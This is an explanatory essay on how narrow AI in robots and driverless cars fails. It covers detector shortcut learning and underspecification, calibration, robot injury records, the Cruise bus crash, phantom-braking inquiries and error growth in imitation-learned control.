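# Narrow AI in Robots: How It Fails, What Changes at Scale, and How Its Safety Can Be Assured

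## Narrow AI in robots: what it does and where it is deployed

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that engineers build or train for one task or a small set of related tasks. In a robot, the task might be detecting people in a camera image or predicting where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Narrow AI helps steer warehouse vehicles and driverless taxis, and it lets some factory arms find loose parts in a bin. Because a robot moves, a software error can injure someone before anyone can check the output.

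Narrow AI has no precise boundary. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) note in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that, under the most extreme definition, any program with an "if" statement is narrow AI and all of its bugs are AI failures. That definition includes almost every factory robot now in use. A more useful test is whether the robot has a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A welding arm that repeats a stored path has no learned component, but the same arm would have one if it used a camera and a neural network to locate the seam.

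Engineers sometimes call narrow AI systems "low-level", a term with no standard definition and two common uses. It can mean that the software does only one job, or that it operates close to the sensors and motors, below the software that chooses the goal. A controller that adjusts the current to a gripper is low-level in both senses. Software that predicts what other drivers will do for a robotaxi is low-level only in the first sense.

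Generalist robots are designed differently, and usually rely on a large multi-purpose model to do the interpreting. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a system that receives a task instruction, for instance in ordinary language, along with sensor readings such as vision and touch, and acts on the world in response. Measuring distance or force would not reveal some of its dangers, such as handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. For narrower machines, safety has mostly meant keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a defined set of bad physical states, such as a collision or too much force on a person, and engineers have decades of mathematics for that. Generalist robots have to avoid bad physical states too. One may form a good plan to pick up a bag of crisps and still crush the bag because of a failure in low-level control,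 the part of the system closest to the motors.

### One control loop in a warehouse

A robot repeats a cycle, called a control loop, many times a second. It senses, estimates what is around it, selects an action and carries it out. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Suppose a driverless vehicle is moving pallets at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, when a worker steps out from between two racks 2 metres ahead and stands still.

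A robot first senses its surroundings. A camera produces a grid of pixels, and a laser scanner times reflected light to measure distances. This step relies on physics and hand-written signal processing. The next step, detection, usually relies on learned software. A neural network takes the pixels and returns a box around part of the image, a label and a confidence score, such as "person, 0.83". A hand-written threshold then determines whether the rest of the software treats the box as a person. If the threshold is 0.85, the software discards this detection, and the later steps run as if the worker were not there.

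The prediction step estimates where the worker will be over the next few seconds. A simple vehicle may use a hand-written rule that assumes the person will keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. Robotaxis generally use a learned component, since drivers and cyclists do not move in straight lines for long. Planning is more often hand-written. A program compares possible paths and speeds, rejects those that pass too close to the predicted position, and picks the best of the rest using a formula for time and energy. The last step is the motor command, in which a feedback rule compares the measured wheel speed with the requested one and corrects the difference. This rule is nearly always hand-written for wheels, though engineers increasingly train the equivalent part for legs and grippers.

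A brief delay in detection can cause a collision. Suppose the loop runs ten times a second, the software and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the vehicle then slows at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.45 metres before braking starts and about 1.1 metres while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so it stops after roughly 1.6 metres, short of the worker. If the detector misses the worker in the first five images, the vehicle covers another 0.75 metres at full speed and hits the worker at about 0.8 metres per second, a little over half its original speed. This happens even though the detector is right from the sixth image onward, and its average over a long test might still be excellent.

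For this reason, many warehouse vehicles carry a separate laser scanner as a backup. It monitors a fixed zone in front of the vehicle and cuts the drive whenever anything enters, whatever it is. The scanner is a simple runtime monitor, which is a separate system that checks a component during operation and overrides it when something crosses a limit. A scanner mounted at ankle height covers only a flat plane, so it may miss a person leaning into the vehicle's path from a ladder.

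### Training and scoring a detector

To train the person detector, engineers collect images and pay people to draw a box around every person in them. The network's internal numbers, called weights, start at arbitrary values, and there may be millions of them. For each batch of images, a program computes the loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's boxes and the human-drawn ones. The program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions, the two sets of boxes mostly agree, even though no one has written down what a person looks like.

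Engineers then score the detector on a test set of images that they kept out of training. The two standard measures are recall, the share of the people present that the detector found, and precision, the share of its detections that were people. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so a warehouse robot stops more often for cardboard boxes and hanging coats.

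A test score estimates average performance on images gathered in the same way as the test set. It gives very little information about performance on other images. If a test set contains 10,000 people, ten of them crouching, and a detector misses only those ten, its recall is 99.9%. The same detector's recall would fall to 80% at a site where one worker in five is crouching to count stock on the bottom shelves. Engineers call such a difference between the training data and the inputs met in use a distribution shift. Crouching is easy to anticipate, but the rare-event tail is a harder problem. It consists of the very many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter, and any test set of practical size contains only a few of them.

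A network can also score well without learning what its engineers intended. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker repeat an often-told story about a vision system that was meant to recognise tanks but learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead. The story may not be true, but this kind of failure can happen. If every tank in the data stands in front of the same kind of scenery, a network can score perfectly in both training and testing by recognising the scenery.

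### Hazard, risk and the operating domain

In safety engineering, harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the loaded pallet vehicle whenever it can move. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Better brakes reduce the risk, but the vehicle is still a hazard. A fence that keeps people and vehicles apart can nearly remove the risk without any change to the vehicle's software.

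None of these can be judged without knowing where the robot works. Its operating domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for: the place, weather, speed, traffic and people present. (The car industry calls this the "operational design domain".) For the pallet vehicle, this might be a dry, level, well-lit floor with trained adults on foot. A wet loading ramp or a group of visiting schoolchildren would be outside that domain. The boundary is harder to put into software than to write in a manual, because the vehicle may have no sensor that detects a wet floor.

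When a robot cannot continue safely, because it has left its operating domain or a sensor has failed, it needs a fallback, which is usually to stop. The resulting state is known in standards as a "minimal risk condition". The risk is called minimal because stopping does not always eliminate it. For example, a stopped vehicle may block a fire exit.

### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China, almost 38,500 in the United States, about 36,200 in Japan and 30,000 in South Korea. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

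These counts of machines do not show how many use AI. The International Federation of Robotics uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot: an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more programmable axes. An arm can meet this definition without a camera or any learned component. Murashov et al. observed in 2016 that most industrial robots did not sense their surroundings. The share with cameras and learned software has probably risen since then, and the federation credits machine vision and AI with widening what robots can do, but its totals do not separate these robots from the rest.

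Mobile and medical robots are classed separately, as service robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, which includes warehouse vehicles and delivery robots, though the release gives no separate figures for them. Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots, 57% more than the year before. About 7,000 full-size humanoids went to commercial and professional users. Most were for specialised work, and they were often remotely controlled by a person, so even the robots that look most general-purpose are mostly doing narrow jobs so far.

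The service-robot figures are yearly sales, so they cannot be added to the 5 million factory robots, which are the total in use. They also come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. Robotaxis appear in neither release, although they provide most of the public evidence on how learned components fail.

### Recorded deaths and injuries outside road traffic

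Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the case descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each case. She found 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. In 24, someone was maintaining the robot, often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

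The cases Layne describes have little to do with mistaken perception. One worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker. In another case, an accidentally tripped light sensor caused a robotic platform to move. The robots had power, and nobody had taken the standard precaution of locking them out, which means shutting off a machine's energy and securing the switch so that it cannot come back on. The sensor worked as intended, but the design assumed that nobody would be standing where the person was.

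The count stayed level over the period, at seven to nine deaths in each span of five or six years. Yearly robot installations worldwide grew about eightfold over roughly the same time, but this is weak evidence that robots became safer, because it compares American deaths with global installations and does not account for how many people worked near the machines.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, and the data on them are newer. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 robot-related claims in a state system that insures about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. About 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. About a fifth were classed as overexertion and bodily reaction, which includes injuries such as a back strained while loading parts, so a "robot-related" injury can occur even when the robot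 works correctly. Claims per year fell by about half over the two decades. Case descriptions can lack important details. In one case, an employee reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand, but the published summary does not give the cause of the movement.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot-related incidents in US severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022. They identify finger amputations as the injury to focus on reducing and call for more structured and detailed accident descriptions. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

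The records do not show how many of these cases involved a learned component. Layne coded the type of robot, whether it was mobile, whether the description mentioned an arm or a cage, and whether maintenance was under way. Suresh and colleagues coded mobility, collaboration with people, caging and power. Neither study has a category for software, and the Ohio descriptions are one to three sentences long. Probably few of the deaths involved a learned component, since Layne judged that most incidents involved traditional industrial robots. This inference from the type of machine is not evidence that learned components are either safe or dangerous.

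A man died at a South Korean produce plant in 2023, after the period covered by all of these studies. According to news reports at the time, a robot had failed to distinguish him from the boxes of vegetables it handled. This may have been a detection error by a learned component, but a hand-written rule to grip whatever breaks a light beam would have the same result. News reports are not enough to determine which kind of software was running.

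The two US government studies cover only workers, so they leave out patients injured by surgical robots. Layne points out that the injury code for surgical robots also covers X-ray machines and much other medical equipment. Reports of harm to patients go to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US. Surgeons steer most surgical robots with hand controls, so a report of a burn or a broken instrument is not in itself evidence about narrow AI.

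### How much harm a narrow system can do

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, start from the premise that, with current technology, the harm an AI system does is limited by the power people put directly under its control. This is close to a design rule for robots. A pallet vehicle that weighs 500 kilograms with its load and moves at 1.5 metres per second carries about 560 joules of energy (half the mass times the speed squared). Halving the speed reduces this to about 140 joules. The warehouse operator can impose that speed limit without knowing anything about the detector, and the limit holds however badly the detector fails.

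The premise is weaker than it may sound, though, because it limits how bad one machine's failure can be but not how often failures happen. People also tend to underestimate how much power they give a machine, because it can do harm without touching anyone, for example by blocking a fire exit. Williams and Yampolskiy add that automated systems no longer malfunction only in isolation, since they now interact with people and with each other in real time. The power also belongs to the software as much as to the machine. If an operator installs one detector in a thousand pallet vehicles, the same model weights affect how all of them move.

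## Perception and prediction errors on unfamiliar input

A network can learn any pattern in its training images that helps it match the human labels. Suppose engineers train the pallet vehicle's person detector on images from one warehouse, where every worker wears an orange vest. The detector may learn to respond to the outline of a human body, to an orange patch at chest height, or to some mixture of the two. Any of these would find nearly everyone in the training and test images, which show the same vests. But a detector that relies on orange patches will miss a visitor in a grey coat, whom one that relies on body outlines would find. The engineers could not have known from the test score which detector they had installed, because both scored the same.

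The grey coat introduces a small distribution shift. Like the scenery in the tank story, the vest is an incidental feature. It accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a network can acquire a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut gives the best score available. The paper cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink may have carried information that was nowhere else in the image, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse. Any network trained on those images should have much the same flaw, and engineers can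 remove it by changing the training images.

The other way is underspecification, in which many different settings of the weights score equally well on the data and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The orange vest is an example if the outline and the vest predict the correct label equally well in the training images.

D'Amour and colleagues also show the problem in a simple textbook model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Setting β to 0.3 and D to 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does setting β to 0.7 and D to 2, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. Yet at the predicted peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. Collecting more early case counts would hardly help, because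 the two predictions diverge only later.

### Fifty networks with different random seeds

To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The researchers then ran all 50 on stress tests, sets of images chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. Some were ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage, such as pixelation or blur. Others came from ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

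They repeated the exercise with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger set of images. These copies differed only in the last stage of training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies (the typical distance from the average) in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
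| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on the standard test. On pixelated images the spread in scores was more than 20 times as wide, and if the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would have been roughly ten points apart. The standard score did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the damaged images, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a weak relationship. Any two copies gave different answers for about 25% of the standard test images in the categories that ObjectNet also covers, and for 51% of the ObjectNet images.

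Most of the lost accuracy was common to all the copies, however. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated images, far more than the copies differed from one another. Even the best of the 50 was wrong about three-quarters of the time on such images. The experiment used still photographs with the distortion at its highest setting, so its figures cannot be applied to a robot's camera. But for robots too, a test on familiar images cannot identify the copy that will cope best with unfamiliar ones.

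### Why the confidence score is a poor warning

A detector can give an unfamiliar image a high confidence score, because the usual formula does not measure how far the image is from the training data. The network first computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores are 4 for "person" and 1 for "not a person", softmax gives 0.95 and 0.05. With two labels, the result depends only on the difference between the raw scores, and an unfamiliar image can also produce a large difference.

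Engineers check confidence scores by measuring calibration, which is how closely the scores match how often the detector is right. If 1,000 detections have a score of 0.8, the detector is calibrated at that level if about 800 of the boxes contain a person, and overconfident if only 600 do.

Calibration is an average, so it can hide a local problem. Suppose 900 of those detections come from the aisles, where 756 are right, and 100 come from beside a sunlit loading door, where 44 are right. In total, 800 of the 1,000 are right, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated, even though fewer than half of the detections it scores at 0.8 beside the door are right.

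Engineers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a network's confidence scores on a set of held-out images, but the correction depends on those images. D'Amour and colleagues tested networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two networks that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training. On a fifth type, for which the researchers had only 287 images, their calibration differed markedly, so at least one network was giving misleading scores. A robot maker that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem.

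The pallet vehicle's threshold of 0.85 may balance misses and false alarms at one site but control neither well at the next. Missing a person altogether is worse, because the detector then draws no box and gives the rest of the software no low score to act on. Engineers can add separate software to look for unfamiliar input during operation, for instance by comparing the answers of several networks trained with different seeds, but these monitors also make errors.

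### The arithmetic of rare situations

Engineers can collect images of grey coats and sunlit doors once they know about them, but doing the same for every rare event takes far longer. Suppose a robotaxi can meet 10,000 types of unusual situation, such as a mattress sliding off a van, and meets each type once in 10 million miles on average. It would then meet one unusual situation every 1,000 miles on average. Fixing one type completely would raise that distance to only 1,000.1 miles. To double it, engineers would have to fix 5,000 types, which would take 20 years at a rate of one every working day, or about 250 a year.

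Driving more miles to collect data helps, but slowly at first. In 1 million miles, a car would meet roughly 950 of the 10,000 types at least once. Solving all of those would raise the distance between unsolved encounters to about 1,100 miles. After 100 million miles, almost no type would remain unseen, and a large fleet could cover that distance fairly quickly.

That conclusion assumes that every type is equally rare. If there were also 10 million types that each turned up once in 10 billion miles, together they would also produce one encounter every 1,000 miles, but 100 million miles of driving would reveal only about 1% of them. Real roads presumably have situations of both kinds, in unknown proportions, so there is no general answer to how many miles of data would be enough.

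Encountering something unfamiliar does not necessarily lead to a crash. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane will handle a mattress even if it has never encountered one before. The important number is the share of unfamiliar situations that the software handles correctly, which stress tests try to estimate.

### The Cruise bus crash

Public records on factory and warehouse robots rarely identify the software, so the best-documented cases involve road vehicles. One is a minor collision in San Francisco on 23 March 2023 between a city bus and a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi unit. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

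Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes how the crash happened. The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the car's software detected the bus's front and rear sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section from view. The bus then slowed, but the software kept predicting the movement of the hidden front section. It wrongly assumed that section was moving forward in traffic and expected the rear section to follow, so the car braked too late. The car hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

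Buses routinely pull out, turn so that one section hides the other, and slow down, but the error occurred only when all three happened close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise traced the flaw to a software release of 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, and knew of no other collision caused by it. The company updated the software on 25 March, and the recall covered 300 vehicles.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, gave a somewhat different account later that year in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus. In her account, the car's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected its data. Neither detail appears in Cruise's recall report.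 The accounts may be compatible, since in both the software relied on an assumption about the bus when the rear of the bus was directly ahead. Neither account makes clear whether the faulty part was a learned component or a hand-written rule.

Cummings uses the crash to illustrate model drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes over time, for example because a fleet moves to a city with different buses. Cruise's chronology does not fit that explanation very well. The software had recognised both sections of the bus at first, and an update introduced the flaw. There is no sign that San Francisco's buses had changed.

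### Phantom braking

The opposite error is to react to something that is not there. In phantom braking, a car slows sharply with no obstacle ahead, and the vehicle behind can run into it. Some false alarms are almost unavoidable because a detector makes so many decisions. A camera system that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly reported an obstacle once in 10 million checks, the car would brake for no reason about once every 280 hours of driving. Raising the threshold for braking would reduce these false alarms, but the system would miss more real obstacles.

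The largest body of complaints concerns Tesla. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022, when it had 314 complaints about cars slowing down while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems was on. It had 758 by May, according to Cummings. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the inquiry, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports supplied by Tesla, with some overlap, covering a population of 695,000 cars. Typically, a car traveling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions.

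Cummings called the cause a mystery in 2023, and the closing document only partly explains it. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The connection is plausible because a camera-only system must infer from the image whether a dark shape is a solid object, whereas radar would normally return no echo from a shadow. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

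Part of that decline may reflect fading attention. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

Honda's cases look more dangerous, though they involve a different function, automatic emergency braking. It brakes hard and is meant to act only when a crash is imminent. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of false activation in Honda CR-V and Accord cars, and it moved its inquiry to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. Reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. The inquiry covered about 3 million vehicles, according to CBT News.

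A separate inquiry covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, an undated page on a consumer complaints website, lists the inquiry as pending. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. Many owners alleged that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal.

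Trucks have the same problem. NHTSA began investigating false braking in Freightliner trucks in 2023, and the inquiry was still active in November 2026, according to *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. Truck drivers have named overpass shadows as one trigger. The reports NHTSA had reviewed when it opened the inquiry included 24 involving a crash and one involving a death, though the reports do not establish that false braking was the cause.

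Phantom braking can come from ordinary software bugs as well as from learned components. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a 2026 recall of more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software failed to save its settings. The software reverted to a default radar position that was too far to the left, so vehicles in the next lane could appear to be in the truck's path. Because this bug produced the same symptom as a perception error, a count of complaints cannot show how often learned components are to blame.

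### Can engineers predict these failures?

Cummings argues that the many ways a driving system can fail are extremely hard to predict, because the system learns from labelled examples and "not every possibility can be modeled". She adds that a car may behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. Her main example is phantom braking. Nobody had anticipated it, and experts at first blamed human drivers for following too closely.

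The experiment with random seeds also supports her, but for a different reason. Even with a complete list of situations, engineers could not tell from an ordinary test score which of several equally good networks would fail in which situation, so they would have to test each network on each kind of input.

Her argument is weaker if it means that engineers cannot foresee even the general kind of failure. A careful engineer could plan tests for low sun, deep shadows and vehicles that block part of their own body from view. A failure that is hard to predict can also be easy to fix. Cruise had a remedy in two days, and Tesla's incident count fell to almost nothing, although both fixes came after the problems had appeared on public roads.

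The usual reply to Cummings is that larger datasets, several types of sensor and newer driving models shrink the problem. Larger datasets do reduce the errors, but they don't make the remaining ones easier to locate. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that increasing data and model size together has improved results on a wide range of stress tests. In their own tests, BiT classified 55.5% of pixelated images correctly, against 19.7% for ResNet-50, a smaller network. But BiT still lost about 30 points of accuracy on those images, and its copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast was changed.

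Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. Tesla's data suggest that its cars had more false braking after they lost their radar. The Cruise car had lidar, radar and cameras, but according to Cummings its software discarded the correct measurement. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that her later study of crashes in California found phantom braking in driverless cars too, although these generally carry several types of sensor.

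The newer models are mostly end-to-end systems, in which one network is trained to turn sensor data into a driving path, without separately built steps for detection, prediction and planning. This removes some hand-written assumptions of the kind that may have misled the Cruise car, but the models still learn shortcuts. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent driving models in a simulator called CARLA, pairing familiar scenarios with altered versions that contained new situations or objects. It found widespread shortcut learning and overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that performance suffers elsewhere. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and the paper limits its claims to simulation. It argues that a model that fails in simulation is not ready for real roads, and that one that passes may still fail on them.

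A change in appearance alone can cause errors. This is hard to establish with ordinary test data, because images of rainy streets often come from a different city, with different road layouts. *The Constant Eye* (2026) avoids this problem by using an image-generating model to change how driving scenes look while leaving the position of roads and objects almost untouched. The end-to-end models it tested proved fragile, even though the correct path had hardly changed. The paper proposes building the driving system on a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, and keeping that model's weights fixed while the rest of the system learns to drive. It reports that this makes driving more robust to changes in appearance. This approach would not necessarily help with an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as the bus pulling out.

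Several conditions can also change at once. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) measures how driving networks respond when the scene, time of day, season, weather and other road users change, separately and together. If each of the five factors had four possible values, there would be 1,024 combinations. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point would cover only 16 of them. A driving system could pass all 16 tests and still fail at night in snow if those tests included night only in summer and snow only by day.

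NHTSA proposed in November 2026 to give carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet a stricter standard for automatic emergency braking, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The standard includes avoiding other vehicles at up to 90 miles per hour. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", but also that existing systems prevent countless crashes. The proposed delay is therefore evidence of slow progress towards a demanding target, and it does not show that current systems do more harm than good.

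These results do not show how fast the problem is shrinking. The 2026 experiments show that recent research models still degrade on unfamiliar input, but they do not measure the commercial systems now on the road. It is also difficult to compare one generation with the next. *ControlledShifts* (2026) notes that researchers have had no shared basis for measuring the robustness of models that predict how other road users will move, across methods and kinds of shift. It proposes a common set of tests and a two-part score for the quality and stability of predictions. Until developers run old and new models through the same tests, it is hard to check a claim that the latest predictor would have handled the San Francisco bus.

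## Learned control: how small errors accumulate and rewards mislead

In a control loop, a mistake affects the decisions that follow. If a vehicle steers slightly too far left, it has to choose its next command from that position. When engineers test a detector on stored images, by contrast, a mistake on one image has no effect on the next.

A learned controller, called a policy, takes in sensor readings and returns an action, such as a steering angle. Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the policy learns to copy what the person does. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a high score, called the reward, more likely. Engineers often use imitation learning first, then reinforcement learning.

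### How copying errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a policy much as a detector is trained, but the labels are the demonstrator's recorded actions instead of human-drawn boxes. Suppose a skilled driver steers the pallet vehicle down the middle of an aisle fifty times. The recordings will contain almost no examples of the vehicle 30 centimetres from a rack. If the policy's own errors take the vehicle that close, they have caused a distribution shift. The policy has few examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake and send the vehicle further off course.

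The damage from a policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in a situation the demonstrator would have met. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. The probability that the policy has made at least one mistake by step t is at most tε. In the worst case it never recovers and every later step has a loss of 1, so the expected extra loss at step t is at most tε. Summing over all steps gives at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), or about εT²/2.

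Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the formal result, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT²

Here J is the expected total cost. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. Over a minute, T is 600 and the limit rises to 360 out of 600. A policy that errs once in a hundred decisions has no useful guarantee even for ten seconds, because the limit is then 100, the highest cost possible.

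The formula describes the worst case, and many robots recover from small errors without help. But Ross and colleagues note that some tasks produce quadratic growth, so no proof could rule it out for every task.

### Correcting the policy's own mistakes

The usual remedy is to collect examples of the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers train a policy on demonstrations, let it run, and record the situations it reaches. The demonstrator then supplies the right action for each one, and the engineers add these examples to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include an example of the vehicle 30 centimetres from the rack, with the steering command that brings it back.

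The extra cost is then at most about uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the policy itself meets. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost for ε = 0.001 and T = 100 falls from 10 to 0.1. (Ross and colleagues' full guarantee for DAgger also includes a constant that does not grow with T.)

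The improvement depends on u being small. A demonstrator can steer a vehicle back to the middle of the aisle in a few steps, but cannot undo the damage once a fork has pierced a chemical drum. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth on every task, even if it can consult the demonstrator while learning. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) also links DAgger's advantage to tasks where the demonstrator can recover from mistakes.

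DAgger also has the practical drawback that a half-trained policy has to control the machine. Several later methods let a person take over before a mistake causes damage, and use the person's corrections as training data. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, describes several of them. One, HG-DAgger, used a human driver's interventions to train a policy in simulated and real cars. Another, HIL-SERL, combined human takeovers with reinforcement learning on physical robots and reached near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. Both need someone to watch the robot closely during training.

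### When actions are continuous

The εT² formula counts wrong actions, which makes sense when a policy chooses from a short list such as left, right and stop. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a policy will almost never match the demonstrator's exactly. Nearly every step would count as wrong, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Engineers therefore have to measure how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's.

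Even on a stable machine, where the effects of a disturbance die away, small errors can grow if the policy's reactions amplify them. Suppose the policy adds 1 millimetre of sideways error at each step, while the machine removes 5% of the accumulated error. The total will never exceed 20 millimetres. But if the policy's reactions make an error grow by 5% a step, a single 1-millimetre error becomes about 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

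Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that this kind of growth can happen even when the machine is stable, both on its own and under the demonstrator's control. They constructed tasks in which, for any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recorded demonstrations, the ratio of its error in use to its error on the training data grows exponentially with the number of steps.

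The proof relies on two machines that the demonstrations do not distinguish. The commands that steady one machine make the other unstable. Both are stable when left alone, so a policy that did nothing would be safe on both, but it would not copy the demonstrator. Any policy that copies well will destabilise one of the machines, and the learner has no data to determine which machine it is controlling.

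In a simulation of one such system, plain behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, had smaller errors, and they shrank further when it carried out actions in blocks of four or eight without reading the sensors in between. Sending no commands, or random ones, caused larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy.

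Acting in blocks can delay the vehicle's response to new events, which this experiment did not measure. At ten decisions a second, a block of eight lasts 0.8 seconds, in which the pallet vehicle travels 1.2 metres. A separate safety filter would have to detect people during that time.

Better data can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations cover enough different situations and the demonstrator keeps the machine steady. They also prove that no method using only recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors for machines that are unstable on their own, such as a robot balancing on two wheels. These are worst-case results for a learner that does not know how the machine responds to commands, so they do not predict how a typical robot arm will behave.

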